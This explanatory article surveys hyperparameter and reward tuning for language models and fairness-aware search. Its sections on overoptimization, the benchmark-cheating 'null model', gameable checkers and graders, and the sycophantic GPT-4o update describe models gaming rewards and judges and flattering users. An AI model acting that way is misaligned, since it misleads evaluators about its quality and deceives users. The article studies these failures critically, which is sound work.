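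The experiments tested how the best gold score depends on M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The score rose with √(log M) as predicted (R² between 0.95 and 0.99), although log M fitted slightly better with the smallest proxy and noisy labels. The experiments selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, and left reinforcement learning and human preferences to future work. The result is therefore better evidence about the limits of preference data than about the right β for a real training run.

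DPO has the same problem even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two related methods at seven values of β, training models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with human ones. As the KL divergence increased, the win rate rose and then fell. Many runs with a low β reached their highest win rate within the first quarter of a single pass over the data. The smallest model had the largest KL divergence, and its win rate began to fall almost immediately.

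The decline did not show up in the statistics that DPO produces during training. Neither the loss nor the accuracy with which the model ranked preferred answers above rejected ones was strongly related to the win rate, so a sweep that chose β by either number would be little better than guessing. Rafailov and colleagues used the win rate as their true score, but a win rate judged by a language model only approximates what people prefer.

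### What a judge win rate measures

A judge win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judging language model prefers one model's answers to another's. It takes far less time and money than asking people, so developers can compute it for every run in a sweep. But judges, like people, tend to prefer longer answers and respond to style, and training can amplify such preferences. Earlier research cited by Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO kept making answers longer after the win rate had stopped improving.

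AlpacaEval 2, a widely used test, compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's and corrects for length. It fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choices from the model, the instruction and the difference in length, then recalculates the win rate with that difference set to zero. For example, if the model itself contributes 0.2 to the fitted log-odds of winning and its longer answers contribute 0.8, the raw win rate is 73 percent and the length-controlled rate is 55 percent.

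The correction adjusts only for length. If the judge also favors headings, a confident tone or flattery, the regression counts those preferences as quality. Training with a length penalty has a similar limitation. When Rafailov and colleagues added such a penalty to DPO, the win rate still rose and then fell as the model drifted, so the model must have been exploiting something other than length.

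Automatic judges can give high scores even to irrelevant answers. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant response to every instruction. It achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5 percent on AlpacaEval 2 and scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, two other automatic tests. The researchers designed these responses to cheat, and a sweep over a few learning rates is very unlikely to produce one by accident. The risk is greater when developers use a judge's score as the reward, because every training step then optimizes for answers that the judge scores highly.

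### Sweeps in Tülu 3 and Olmo 3

*Tulu 3* (2024) describes in unusual detail how the Allen Institute for AI post-trained models based on Meta's Llama 3.1. The team chose most settings by their average score on a development set of benchmarks, which ranged from mathematics to safety and included AlpacaEval 2. It kept a separate set of tests for the finished models.

One early sweep used a version of DPO that divides each answer's log-probabilities by its length. Its β looks large for this reason. On a 50-token answer, a β of 5 has the same effect as 0.1 in ordinary DPO. The model averaged 55.7 before this stage. After three passes over the preference data at a learning rate of 0.0000005, it scored:

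| β | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 46.8 | 53.4 | 55.2 | 55.7 |

None of these settings improved the model. With a β of 5, cutting the learning rate to a fifth raised the score to 56.1, and keeping the original rate but making only one pass raised it to 57.3. A higher β, a lower learning rate and fewer steps should all reduce drift, and all three helped, which fits the over-optimization explanation. The team did not report results for the higher values of β with one pass, so a better combination may exist.

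The best learning rate also depended on the data. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a rate of 0.0000005 gave a score of 72.7 on one mixture of preference data, compared with 71.2 for 0.0000002. On the final mixture, the lower rate gave 74.4 and the higher rate 71.1. Differences of this size need some caution because, in the earlier fine-tuning stage, three 70-billion-parameter runs that differed only in their random seed scored 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6.

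Some developers also search over random seeds. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) describes a DPO sweep over four learning rates, two values of β and four dataset sizes, followed by five seeds for the best combination. Keeping the best seed produces a good model to release, but it makes the settings look better than they are. If scores vary across seeds with a standard deviation of half a point, the best of five will average about 0.6 points above the mean.

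Compute also influenced which method the Tülu team tuned. A PPO run took about 28 hours on two machines and a DPO run about 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much machine time. PPO scored slightly lower without much tuning, and the team did most of its preference experiments with DPO. That was a sensible use of compute, but the lower PPO score does not show that DPO would win if both were tuned equally.

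For *Olmo 3* (2025), the institute trained its own base models and then taught them to reason at length. In the first fine-tuning stage, the team swept the learning rate, used benchmarks to shortlist checkpoints, and then questioned each one by hand in what it calls "vibe-tests". It produced the final model for this stage by taking a weighted average of two checkpoints trained at different learning rates. In the DPO stage, the team swept both the learning rate and the amount of data, because stopping early was important for good results.

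Reinforcement learning took too much time and compute for a full search. The team tested individual datasets for 500 to 1,000 steps, tried changes to the algorithm mainly on mathematics, and only occasionally ran the whole mixture. It developed the mixture on the 7-billion-parameter model and reused it for the 32-billion-parameter one. Generating answers took most of the compute, using about five times as much as the weight updates for the larger model and 14 times as much for the smaller.

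The Olmo team removed the KL penalty and reports that this did not cause over-optimization or instability. That is plausible for mathematics, where a program checks the answer, but less certain for open-ended chat, where the reward came from a judge model, Qwen3 32B. The 7-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 50.6 to 52.1 percent during reinforcement learning, but this is weak evidence against over-optimization because the AlpacaEval judge and the reward judge may share biases.

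### When a program checks the answer

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a program that checks each answer. In *Tulu 3*, an answer earned 10 points if it was correct and none otherwise. For mathematics problems, the program compared the final answer with the known solution. For instructions with precise constraints, such as a word limit, it checked whether the response met them. These rewards worked better alone than combined with a reward model's score, which mainly added noise.

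The score is now a fact about the answer, but it still covers only part of what people want. The 8-billion-parameter model changed as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 56.1 | 55.0 |
| Safety | 87.2 | 85.5 |

The team picked the final checkpoint by its performance on MATH and IFEval. Other runs reached 89.4 on GSM8K or 84.8 on IFEval but tended to do worse elsewhere. The drop in safety may be partly noise. Refusing harmless requests also lowers the safety score, so the model did not necessarily give more harmful answers.

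The team swept β from 0.1 down to 0.01 or lower and found over-optimization here too. Lower values led to more drift, which usually reduced the average over all benchmarks and did not reliably improve even the mathematics rewards. In early trials with the 70-billion-parameter model, a higher learning rate made the KL divergence jump and the average score fall. The final run used a lower rate, and its divergence stayed below 1. That run's β is uncertain because the report gives 0.7 in one place and 0.07 in another.

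A checker can also reject correct answers or accept bad ones. When the team allowed three ways of marking the final answer to a MATH problem instead of one, some scores rose by up to 10 points, because the stricter checker had been rejecting correct answers over their format. A checker for constraints would give the full reward to a response that stayed under a word limit and included every required keyword but didn't answer the question. Tests of computer code can pass a program that fails on inputs they do not cover.

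Even with a perfect checker, the best setting can depend on how the results are summarized. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* reports a learning-rate sweep in which a 1.7-billion-parameter model answered each problem from the AIME mathematics competition 16 times. A rate of 0.000005 gave the highest share of problems with at least one correct answer, while 0.00001 gave the highest average share of correct answers. The first measure suits a user who can check many attempts, and the second suits a user who will see only one.

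### Predicting a large run from a small one

Short trials can mislead in reinforcement learning as they do in pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by Khatri and colleagues, proposes fitting a curve to the early part of a run and extending it. The success rate R after compute C follows

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start and A is the ceiling that the run approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. Consider two recipes that both start at 40 percent and have B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 70 percent and a C_mid of 10,000 GPU hours, while the second has a ceiling of 60 percent and a C_mid of 2,500:

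| GPU hours | 5,000 | 10,000 | 90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First recipe | 50.0% | 55.0% | 67.0% |
| Second recipe | 53.3% | 56.0% | 59.5% |

A sweep that stopped at 5,000 or 10,000 hours would choose the second recipe, which is much worse in the long run. A good estimate of the two ceilings would prevent this mistake.

Khatri and colleagues measured the success rate every 100 steps on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 answers to each. They generally left the first 1,500 GPU hours out of the curve fit. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, the study used more than 400,000 GPU hours and produced ScaleRL, a recipe that combines existing techniques. The same curve described models of different sizes. A large mixture-of-experts model surpassed an 8-billion-parameter model's results with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

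The ceiling is hard to estimate before a run gets close to it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the curve usually flattens only late in training, beyond what most developers can afford. Over the range they do reach, a common alternative is to fit a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Both the curve and the line fitted the observed results almost perfectly (R² above 0.99 on average). Predictions were reliable up to about twice the compute for mathematics and for average scores, but less reliable for coding and planning. In the example above, a developer would have to extrapolate at least ninefold to see the full difference between the recipes.

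The Olmo 3 team released its 32-billion-parameter model after 750 steps of reinforcement learning and later continued to 2,300, when it stopped for lack of compute while performance was still improving. Even an accurate prediction of final performance would cover only the success rate on problems like those in training, not side effects such as the fall in Tülu 3's safety score.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

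In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, excessively agreeable. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on April 25 and began to reverse it three days later. The update combined several training changes, rather than resulting from a hyperparameter sweep, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

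OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one of the changes as a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably made this worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and the post reports no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

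The new model did well on most offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but no evaluation used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

A search could tune the relative weights of reward signals, much as population-based training tuned the rewards of game-playing agents. A search that used the same evaluations and user feedback as its objective would probably have selected this update too. OpenAI has since said that it will add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and allow concerns about behavior to block a launch even when the metrics look good.

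## Can fairness, robustness and safety be part of the search?

A search can include any quality that a program can measure, but several qualities rarely improve together. A lender might be able to make its credit model more accurate only by widening the gap between the shares of men and women it approves. Suppose tuning has produced these four models, with the gap in percentage points:

| | A | B | C | D |
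|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90 | 88 | 87 | 84 |
| Gap | 12 | 5 | 7 | 2 |

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. B dominates C because it is more accurate and has a smaller gap. No model dominates A, B or D, so these three form the Pareto front. Replacing one of them with any other model can improve one measure only by worsening another.

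Researchers usually compare whole fronts by their hypervolume. With two measures, this is the area between the front and a reference point worse than all its models. If the reference point is 80 percent accuracy and a gap of 15, A, B and D cover an area of 98. C adds nothing because B covers C's whole area. A contributes 6 of the 98, but it would contribute 16 of 148 if the reference gap were 20. The choice of reference point therefore affects how much a search gains by finding extreme models. The computation needed also grows exponentially with the number of measures, as Franceschi and colleagues note.

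### A weight, a limit or the whole front

The simplest way to handle two measures is to combine them into a weighted sum, such as accuracy − w · gap:

| | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.2 | 87.6 | 87.0 | 85.6 | 83.6 | A |
| w = 0.5 | 84.0 | 85.5 | 83.5 | 83.0 | B |
| w = 2 | 66.0 | 78.0 | 73.0 | 80.0 | D |

The weight is the number of points of accuracy someone would give up to narrow the gap by one point, so choosing it is a value judgment. A search for accuracy alone has a weight of zero and picks A. The choice changes from A to B at a weight of 0.29 and from B to D at 1.33.

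A second approach is to set a limit and look for the most accurate model within it. In this example, the search selects B with a limit of 5 points and D with a limit of 4, so tightening the limit by one point lowers accuracy by four points. This approach suits cases where a law or regulator has already set the limit. One example is the 80 percent rule for disparate impact, under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of another's.

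The third approach is to search for the whole front and let people choose from it afterwards. This can find models that no weighted sum would select. Suppose tuning also produced a model with 85 percent accuracy and a gap of 4. No other model dominates it, but it would beat B only at weights above 3 and D only at weights below 0.5. No weight meets both conditions, so a weighted sum would never select this model, even though it would be the best choice if the gap were limited to 4.

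### Searching under a fairness limit

Perrone, Donini and colleagues (2020) took the second approach in *Fair Bayesian Optimization*. Their method, FairBO, fits one Gaussian process to the model's performance and another to its fairness gap. It scores each candidate by multiplying its expected improvement by the probability that it meets the limit. For example, a candidate with an expected improvement of 0.020 and a 90 percent chance of meeting the limit scores 0.018. One with an expected improvement of 0.031 but only a 40 percent chance scores 0.012, so FairBO tries the first. Until it finds a model that meets the limit, FairBO uses the probability alone.

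The team at Amazon Web Services tuned four kinds of model on three public data sets. Adult is used to predict whether a person earns over $50,000 a year, German Credit who is a good credit risk, and COMPAS who will reoffend. The team allowed a gap of at most 5 percentage points between the rates at which two groups receive a positive prediction. For a random forest on Adult, FairBO found a good model within this limit five times faster than random search. Ordinary Bayesian optimization sometimes kept exploring accurate models with large gaps and never found an acceptable one.

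They also compared FairBO with specialized methods for making models fairer, using a linear model and a looser limit of 10 points:

| Validation error | Adult | German Credit | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| FERM, a fairness constraint built into training | 16.4% | 18.5% | 28.5% |
| FairBO | 17.5% | 19.6% | 30.7% |
| SMOTE, rebalanced training data | 17.8% | 20.6% | 32.1% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 23.7% | 22.7% | 32.7% |

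FERM did best, but its constraint works only for certain models and one definition of fairness. Adversarial debiasing had about the same error on the Adult dataset as a model that predicts a low income for everyone.

These errors come from the same held-out data that guided the search, so they are probably too low. The gap may be even less reliable because it depends on the smaller group. The team held out 30 percent of German Credit's 1,000 records, roughly 90 women and 210 men. If a model approves about 70 percent of each group, the measured gap has a standard error of nearly 6 points, which is larger than the stricter limit. After 100 trials, some settings will meet the limit by luck.

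Perrone and colleagues also found that the hyperparameters that most affect the gap are usually those that control regularization, such as the maximum depth of a tree or the penalty on large weights. A heavily regularized model is less able to tell the groups apart. In the extreme case, it gives everyone the same answer, which satisfies every common definition of group fairness but makes its predictions useless.

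### Fraud detection with a weighted score

In *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021), Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues at Feedzai, a company that detects financial fraud, used a much larger dataset of more than 500,000 bank account applications. The models had to catch as much fraud as possible while rejecting fewer than 5 percent of legitimate applicants. The fairness score was the lowest rejection rate for legitimate applicants in any age group, divided by the highest. A score of 35 percent means that if the worst-treated group has 10 percent of its legitimate applicants rejected, the best-treated group has 3.5 percent rejected.

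The team added this score to random search, TPE and Hyperband, using the weighted sum

α · fraud caught + (1 − α) · fairness score

They chose a weighted sum because the fronts in their data mostly bulged outwards, so there were few models of the kind that such sums miss. All the searches had the same training budget. Averaged over 15 runs, the results on separate test data were:

| Search | Fraud caught | Fairness score |
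|---|---|---|
| Hyperband | 68.4% | 35.2% |
| Hyperband, α = 0.5 | 52.6% | 81.3% |
| Hyperband, automatic α | 64.0% | 74.2% |
| TPE | 68.5% | 33.7% |
| TPE, α = 0.5 | 59.2% | 80.0% |

With the automatic weight, the fairness score rose by 111 percent in relative terms and fraud detection fell by 6 percent. The search showed no sign of overfitting the fairness score, which was higher on the test data than on the validation data (68.1 percent).

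The automatic weight is

α = 0.5 · (average fairness − average performance) + 0.5

where the averages cover the models trained so far. If those models average 0.3 on fairness and 0.6 on performance, α is 0.35 and fairness gets a weight of 0.65. This saves people from choosing a number, but the number then depends on which models the search happened to try, not on what an unjust rejection costs the applicant. The difference between the fixed and automatic weights was 11 points of fraud detection. Cruz and colleagues also suggest deriving α from the amount an organization would spend to prevent one wrongful rejection, or showing the front to the people affected by the decision.

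People also have to choose the fairness measure. In an earlier paper, *A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization* (2020), the team based this choice on whether a positive prediction leads to help or a penalty. For help, such as funding for a school, they compared how often deserving cases in each group received it. For a penalty, such as a refused account, they compared how often members of each group were wrongly penalized.

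### Fairer architectures for face recognition

*Rethinking Bias Mitigation* (Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues, 2022) searched for a front and included the network's architecture in the search. The team first trained 29 existing architectures with various optimizers, learning rates and loss functions, in a total of 355 runs on two collections of celebrity photographs, CelebA and VGGFace2. A network made an error when the photograph it placed closest to a given one showed somebody else. To measure fairness, the team counted how many photographs of other people the network ranked ahead of the right person, and took the difference between the averages for men and women.

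Among reasonably accurate models, the correlation between error and this disparity was only 0.11 on CelebA and 0.29 on VGGFace2, so choosing the most accurate model would do little to reduce the disparity. The team then searched 729 variants of the best architecture, along with the optimizer, learning rate and loss function. They used SMAC with Hyperband's early stopping and combined the two objectives with ParEGO, which varies their weights to reach different parts of the Pareto front.

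On CelebA, one of the new models had an error of 3.22 percent and a disparity of 1.96. The standard ArcFace model had a disparity of 4.6, and its error is listed as 11.30 percent in one part of the paper and 4.35 percent in another. On VGGFace2, the new model had a slightly lower disparity than the best existing architecture (0.23 compared with 0.27) but a slightly higher error (3.66 percent compared with 3.56 percent), so neither was better on both measures.

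The paper's most striking result, a disparity of 0.03, came from also flipping some training labels at random for the group that the model recognized better. But the same label flipping more than doubled the disparity of the other two new CelebA models, from 2.27 to 5.46 and from 1.96 to 4.50. Because the effect varied so much between models, the 0.03 may be due in large part to chance.

The evidence from new data is stronger. Without further training, the VGGFace2 model matched 96.6 percent of faces correctly on another collection, compared with 93.0 percent for the best existing model in the test. The search had measured disparity only by gender, but the new models also had smaller disparities by race and age on data sets with those labels. A simple classifier could predict gender from the last layer of the new VGGFace2 model with 70 percent accuracy, compared with 86 to 91 percent for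 the existing models. The lower accuracy fits Perrone and colleagues' idea that fairer models are less able to distinguish the groups.

### Population-based training with several objectives

Ordinary PBT replaces the models with the lowest scores, so with several objectives it needs another way to rank them. MO-PBT, by Dushatskiy and colleagues, first sorts the models into layers. The first layer is the Pareto front, the second is the front of the remaining models, and so on. Within the first layer, the model with the best score on one chosen measure ranks first, and each following place goes to the model furthest from those already ranked. Ranking by distance keeps the population spread along the front. In the credit example, A ranks first, D second because it is furthest from A, B third, and C last because it is in the second layer. MO-PBT would then replace C with a copy of A, perturb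 the copied hyperparameters and continue training.

The team used populations of 32 and replaced the bottom quarter after every two passes over the data. For the tests of adversarial robustness, the second objective was accuracy on images with small changes designed to fool the classifier. The training loss was

ordinary loss + λ · change in the predictions when the image is altered

MO-PBT tuned λ together with data augmentation. On test data from the CIFAR-10 image dataset, its front had a hypervolume of 35.0, compared with 24.5 for PBT that selected only for accuracy. On validation data, its advantage over random search was smaller, at 35.4 to 33.8. MO-PBT also came first in the fairness tests, but sometimes by very little. On the Adult test data, its hypervolume was 3.79, compared with 3.75 for a multi-objective version of ASHA.

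The robustness figures apply to one method of altering images, with settings taken from earlier research. A model that resists this method may still fail against a stronger attack that the search did not include.

In one fairness test, many models in the population gave every photograph the same label. Their fairness gap was zero, so only another model with a gap of zero could dominate them. Dushatskiy and colleagues proposed treating any model no more accurate than these as dominated, which adds a minimum accuracy to the search for the Pareto front. Larger populations helped, especially with three objectives, because the models then have to cover a surface instead of a curve.

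### Can fairness be reduced to a number?

All four studies assume that someone has chosen a suitable measure of fairness. Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Fairness be Automated?*, argue that no measure can capture everything that philosophers, lawyers and sociologists mean by fairness. Their examples show how a search can improve a fairness score without helping anyone.

Suppose a model wrongly rejects 4 percent of one group and 8 percent of another. Raising the first group's rate to 8 percent removes the gap, but it wrongly rejects more people without helping the second group. An employer could equalize the shares of men and women it interviews by inviting the least qualified women, who would then fail at the next stage. Weerts and colleagues consider such extreme cases unlikely to appear on a Pareto front, but subtler versions could be hard to notice.

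Common definitions of fairness also conflict. If 40 percent of one group and 20 percent of another will repay a loan, a perfect predictor will approve the two groups at rates 20 points apart. Limiting that gap to 5 points would exclude the predictor, even though it would get a perfect score on a fairness measure based on errors. Whether the approval gap is the right measure depends partly on why the repayment rates differ, and the search has no information about that.

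The labels may be wrong too. Arrest records reflect both where police patrol and who commits crimes, so a model can have the same error rate for each group on those records and still treat the groups unequally. A larger held-out set of the same records would not reveal this. A deployed model can also influence which data people collect later, so the gap between groups may change after it is measured.

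A search over models also leaves out decisions about how to use a model and whether to use one at all. A court could send people whom a model labels high-risk to a community program instead of jail, which would make each false alarm less harmful. Dooley and colleagues warn that reducing bias in face recognition does not settle whether anyone should use it.

Weerts and colleagues still think that a limited measure is often better than none, because refusing to quantify fairness would leave current practice in place and people who tune models by hand face the same difficulties. The bank study supports this. A search that ignored fairness selected models with a fairness score of about 35 percent, so leaving fairness out also had consequences for applicants. The more balanced models found with the automatic weight approved an average of 411 more legitimate older applicants a month, so their higher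 fairness score did not come only from treating younger applicants worse.

I find that reply persuasive only for measures whose effects someone then checks, as Feedzai did by counting approvals.

### Weights and limits for language models

Language-model developers already use a weighted sum when they choose settings by averaging several benchmarks, but an average can hide a trade-off. During reinforcement learning, for example, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model gained as many points on the MATH benchmark as it lost on safety, so an average that counted both equally would show no change. Poolside's search for a data mixture and Yandex's fitted law gave safety no weight.

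Safe reinforcement learning from human feedback, or safe RLHF, sets a limit instead. Developers train one model to score how helpful an answer is and another to score how harmful it is. Training then maximizes

helpfulness − λ · (average harm − limit)

and regularly updates the multiplier with

new λ = max(0, λ + η · (average harm − limit))

where η controls the speed of adjustment. Suppose the limit is 0.10, η is 2 and λ is 1. If average harm is 0.25, λ rises to 1.3 and the penalty becomes stronger. If harm then falls to 0.05, λ drops to 1.2. As in PBT, the setting changes during training, but this method needs only one model and a fixed rule. People choose the limit and the program finds the weight.

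The limit applies to an average, which can hide rare but severe harms. An average harm score of 0.10 could mean that every answer is slightly objectionable, or that one answer in a hundred scores 10 and the rest score zero. The reward and harm scores both come from learned models, so training can exploit errors in the harm model just as it exploits errors in an ordinary reward model.

Another technique, called rewarded soups, approximates a whole front. Developers fine-tune one copy of a model for each reward and then average the copies' weights:

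θ = a · θ₁ + (1 − a) · θ₂

Here θ₁ might come from training for helpfulness and θ₂ from training for harmlessness. Moving a from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 gives eleven models, including the two originals, from two training runs. This can work because both copies start from the same pretrained model and often stay close enough for their averages to work well. Developers still have to test each average, since it may not lie on the true front.

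A search over language models also needs a measure of excessive refusal, or it may favor a model that refuses everything, much like the classifiers that gave every photograph the same label. At least three measures are therefore useful: harmful answers, refusals of harmless requests, and general ability. The MO-PBT results suggest that a third objective would require training more models, and each would take far more compute than an image classifier.

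### Rare failures and short tests

Safety is harder to measure than accuracy because serious failures can be rare. If a model gives no harmful answers to 1,000 test prompts, the true rate on such prompts could still be as high as 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Suppose one setting fails once in 10,000 prompts and another once in 100,000. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the worse setting has about a 90 percent chance of showing no failures, so the two would usually tie.

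Measuring common failures also requires large tests. Separating failure rates of 5 and 4 percent by two standard errors takes about 3,400 prompts per model, so a search with 100 trials would need to generate and grade about 340,000 answers. People testing by hand can find problems that a fixed set of prompts misses, but they cannot test every trial.

Automatic graders are faster than human graders but easier to fool. If a grader counts any answer that opens with an apology as a refusal, a search may select a model that apologizes and then gives harmful instructions.

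Small proxies make the problem worse. Poolside could easily add a safety term to its search for a data mixture, but its proxies have no post-training, so their refusals would be a poor guide to the finished assistant's. A more practical design would enforce a harm limit during the search, using a check that needs little compute, then test a few finalists with new prompts and human experts. Even then, the tests would catch only the kinds of failure that someone had thought to look for. The tests that OpenAI used to approve its GPT-4o update, for example, did not check for sycophancy.

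## Can language-model agents run the search themselves?

Most of the searches described so far choose from options that people listed in advance. Bayesian optimization can pick a learning rate between two limits, but it cannot try a new kind of layer unless someone has added that option. A language-model agent that edits the training code can change hyperparameter values, but it can also write a new part of the network and tune it.

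### Karpathy's autoresearch

The best-known program of this kind comes from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who now works independently. Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, describes a setup with three main files. One prepares the data and measures the result, and the agent may not change it. Another contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop, and the agent can edit any of it. The third holds plain-language instructions, which a person writes. The agent then repeats this loop:

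1. Edit the training code.
2. Train a small language model for five minutes on one GPU.
3. Measure its validation loss.
4. Keep the edit if the loss fell, and otherwise discard it.

This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. The program measures loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of held-out text. This unit does not depend on how a model splits text into tokens, so models with different vocabularies can be compared. If tokens average 4.5 bytes, the loss of 3.1 per token from the first section equals about 0.99 bits per byte.

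The fixed time limit rewards faster code as well as better learning, because a faster program processes more text in five minutes. The best model therefore depends on the GPU, and Karpathy warns that results from different machines are not comparable.

Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the agent worked on a 12-layer model, and the same changes then cut the "time to GPT-2" of a 24-layer model from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or about 11 percent. nanochat's *Time-to-GPT-2 Leaderboard* defines this as the training time a model needs to match the 2019 model GPT-2 on the CORE benchmark score. This result is better evidence than the lower loss alone because the changes helped a larger model on a measure the agent had not optimized. However, Karpathy did not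 give another tuner the same number of runs.

A Hacker News reader asked how the agent differed from a hyperparameter tuner, since all the improvements shown seemed to be changes to settings. Karpathy replied that "the notion of a 'hyperparameter' dissolves" when an agent can rewrite the code. He added that an agent working one run at a time can find a good value in fewer runs than a parallel sweep, but he agreed that many of the agent's changes tuned existing settings. A commenter in a later Hacker News thread claimed that Bayesian optimization would have found most of those changes much faster.

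Karpathy's second round produced better examples of changes that an ordinary tuner could not make. He still directed the agent, telling it to look for ideas in a related project, and the time to GPT-2 fell from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. He said on Hacker News that the agent mostly tuned settings but also wrote new architecture code, some of which helped.

### Nine methods on the same task

Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, compared nine methods on the autoresearch task, which trains a model with about 50 million parameters. Random search, TPE, CMA-ES and SMAC were the four classical methods. Two were versions of LLAMBO, which uses a language model as the surrogate that predicts how well each candidate will do. Two others used an agent, which chose values for a fixed list of settings in one and edited the code freely in the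 other. The ninth, Centaur, combines CMA-ES with a language model.

Every method except the code-editing agent searched the same 14 hyperparameters, including the number of layers, two batch-size settings, four learning rates and weight decay. A program extracted this list from Karpathy's code, but people set the ranges. Each method had 24 hours of training time, in trials of five minutes, and the team repeated every search with three random seeds. All the searches started from Karpathy's default settings, which gave a loss of about 0.991. The main comparison used Qwen3.5, an open model with 27 billion parameters, and the team also tried stronger models with the code-editing agent and Centaur:

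| Method | Best loss, bits per byte | Standard deviation | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur, Qwen | 0.9763 | 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 11% |
| Code-editing agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC | 0.9778 | 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 16% |
| Code-editing agent, Qwen | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 12% |
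| LLAMBO, original design | 0.9862 | 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, Optuna version | 0.9882 | 0.0012 | 61% |
| Agent with 14 settings, Qwen | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 1% |

TPE and the Opus code-editing agent are effectively tied, because their losses differ by 0.0002 and each varied by about ten times that between seeds. Centaur with Opus beat TPE by 0.0029, roughly two standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive with three seeds. CMA-ES by itself reached a loss of 0.9741 in one run but only 0.9829 in another.

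The time limit excludes the time the language models take to write their proposals, which gives them an advantage. Even so, the classical methods matched the Qwen code-editing agent's result about four times as fast. The agents were also at a disadvantage because they could not search papers or use other tools. Developers have since released stronger models, so the tie between TPE and the Opus agent may already be out of date.

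### Memory failures and past trials

A trial fails if the model or batch is too large for the GPU's memory. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that avoiding these failures matters more than trying varied settings. I think their figures only partly support this. A failed trial took less than 30 seconds, so it wasted little of the budget. Random search completed about 250 trials per seed, and TPE about 280. The agent limited to 14 settings almost never ran out of memory, yet it did worst because it barely moved from the defaults.

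The failures are more useful as evidence of whether a method learns from its history. TPE and CMA-ES kept their failure rates low by updating an explicit record of which regions had worked. The original LLAMBO design had access to all its past failures, yet almost half its trials ran out of memory, nearly as many as in random search. The Optuna version of LLAMBO failed even more often, but that is weaker evidence about the language model because the part that predicts scores doesn't receive the failed trials.

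Stronger models had fewer such failures when they edited code. The rate was 19 percent with a 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, 12 percent with the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 5 percent with Opus. The improvement could come from better use of past trials or from more prior knowledge of GPU memory.

### How Centaur divides the work

On about 30 percent of trials, Centaur shows the language model the center, step size and shape of the distribution CMA-ES samples from, along with the five best settings and the last 20 results. The model can then replace the settings CMA-ES proposed, and it nearly always does. CMA-ES updates its distribution with the result in either case.

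In one trial, CMA-ES proposed a batch of 61 sequences on the GPU and let every layer attend to the full text. The language model changed the batch size to 64, which suits the hardware better, and limited attention to nearby text, which saves memory. The trial gave the lowest loss in that search up to that point. CMA-ES receives only settings and scores, so it could have found these improvements only by trial and error.

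However, the language model proposed 32 percent of the trials in that search but produced only 6 of the 24 new best results. Its proposals were slightly less likely to set a record than those of CMA-ES. They may have helped indirectly, by moving CMA-ES towards better regions. With Qwen, Centaur was also much more consistent than CMA-ES alone.

The share of trials that the language model controls matters as much as the choice of model. The 0.8-billion-parameter model reached a loss of 0.9744 when it controlled 10 percent of trials, almost as good as Opus with 30 percent. When the 27-billion-parameter model controlled 80 percent, the loss rose to 0.9902, far worse than CMA-ES by itself. The tests at 10 and 80 percent used only two seeds each.

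### Results from other searches

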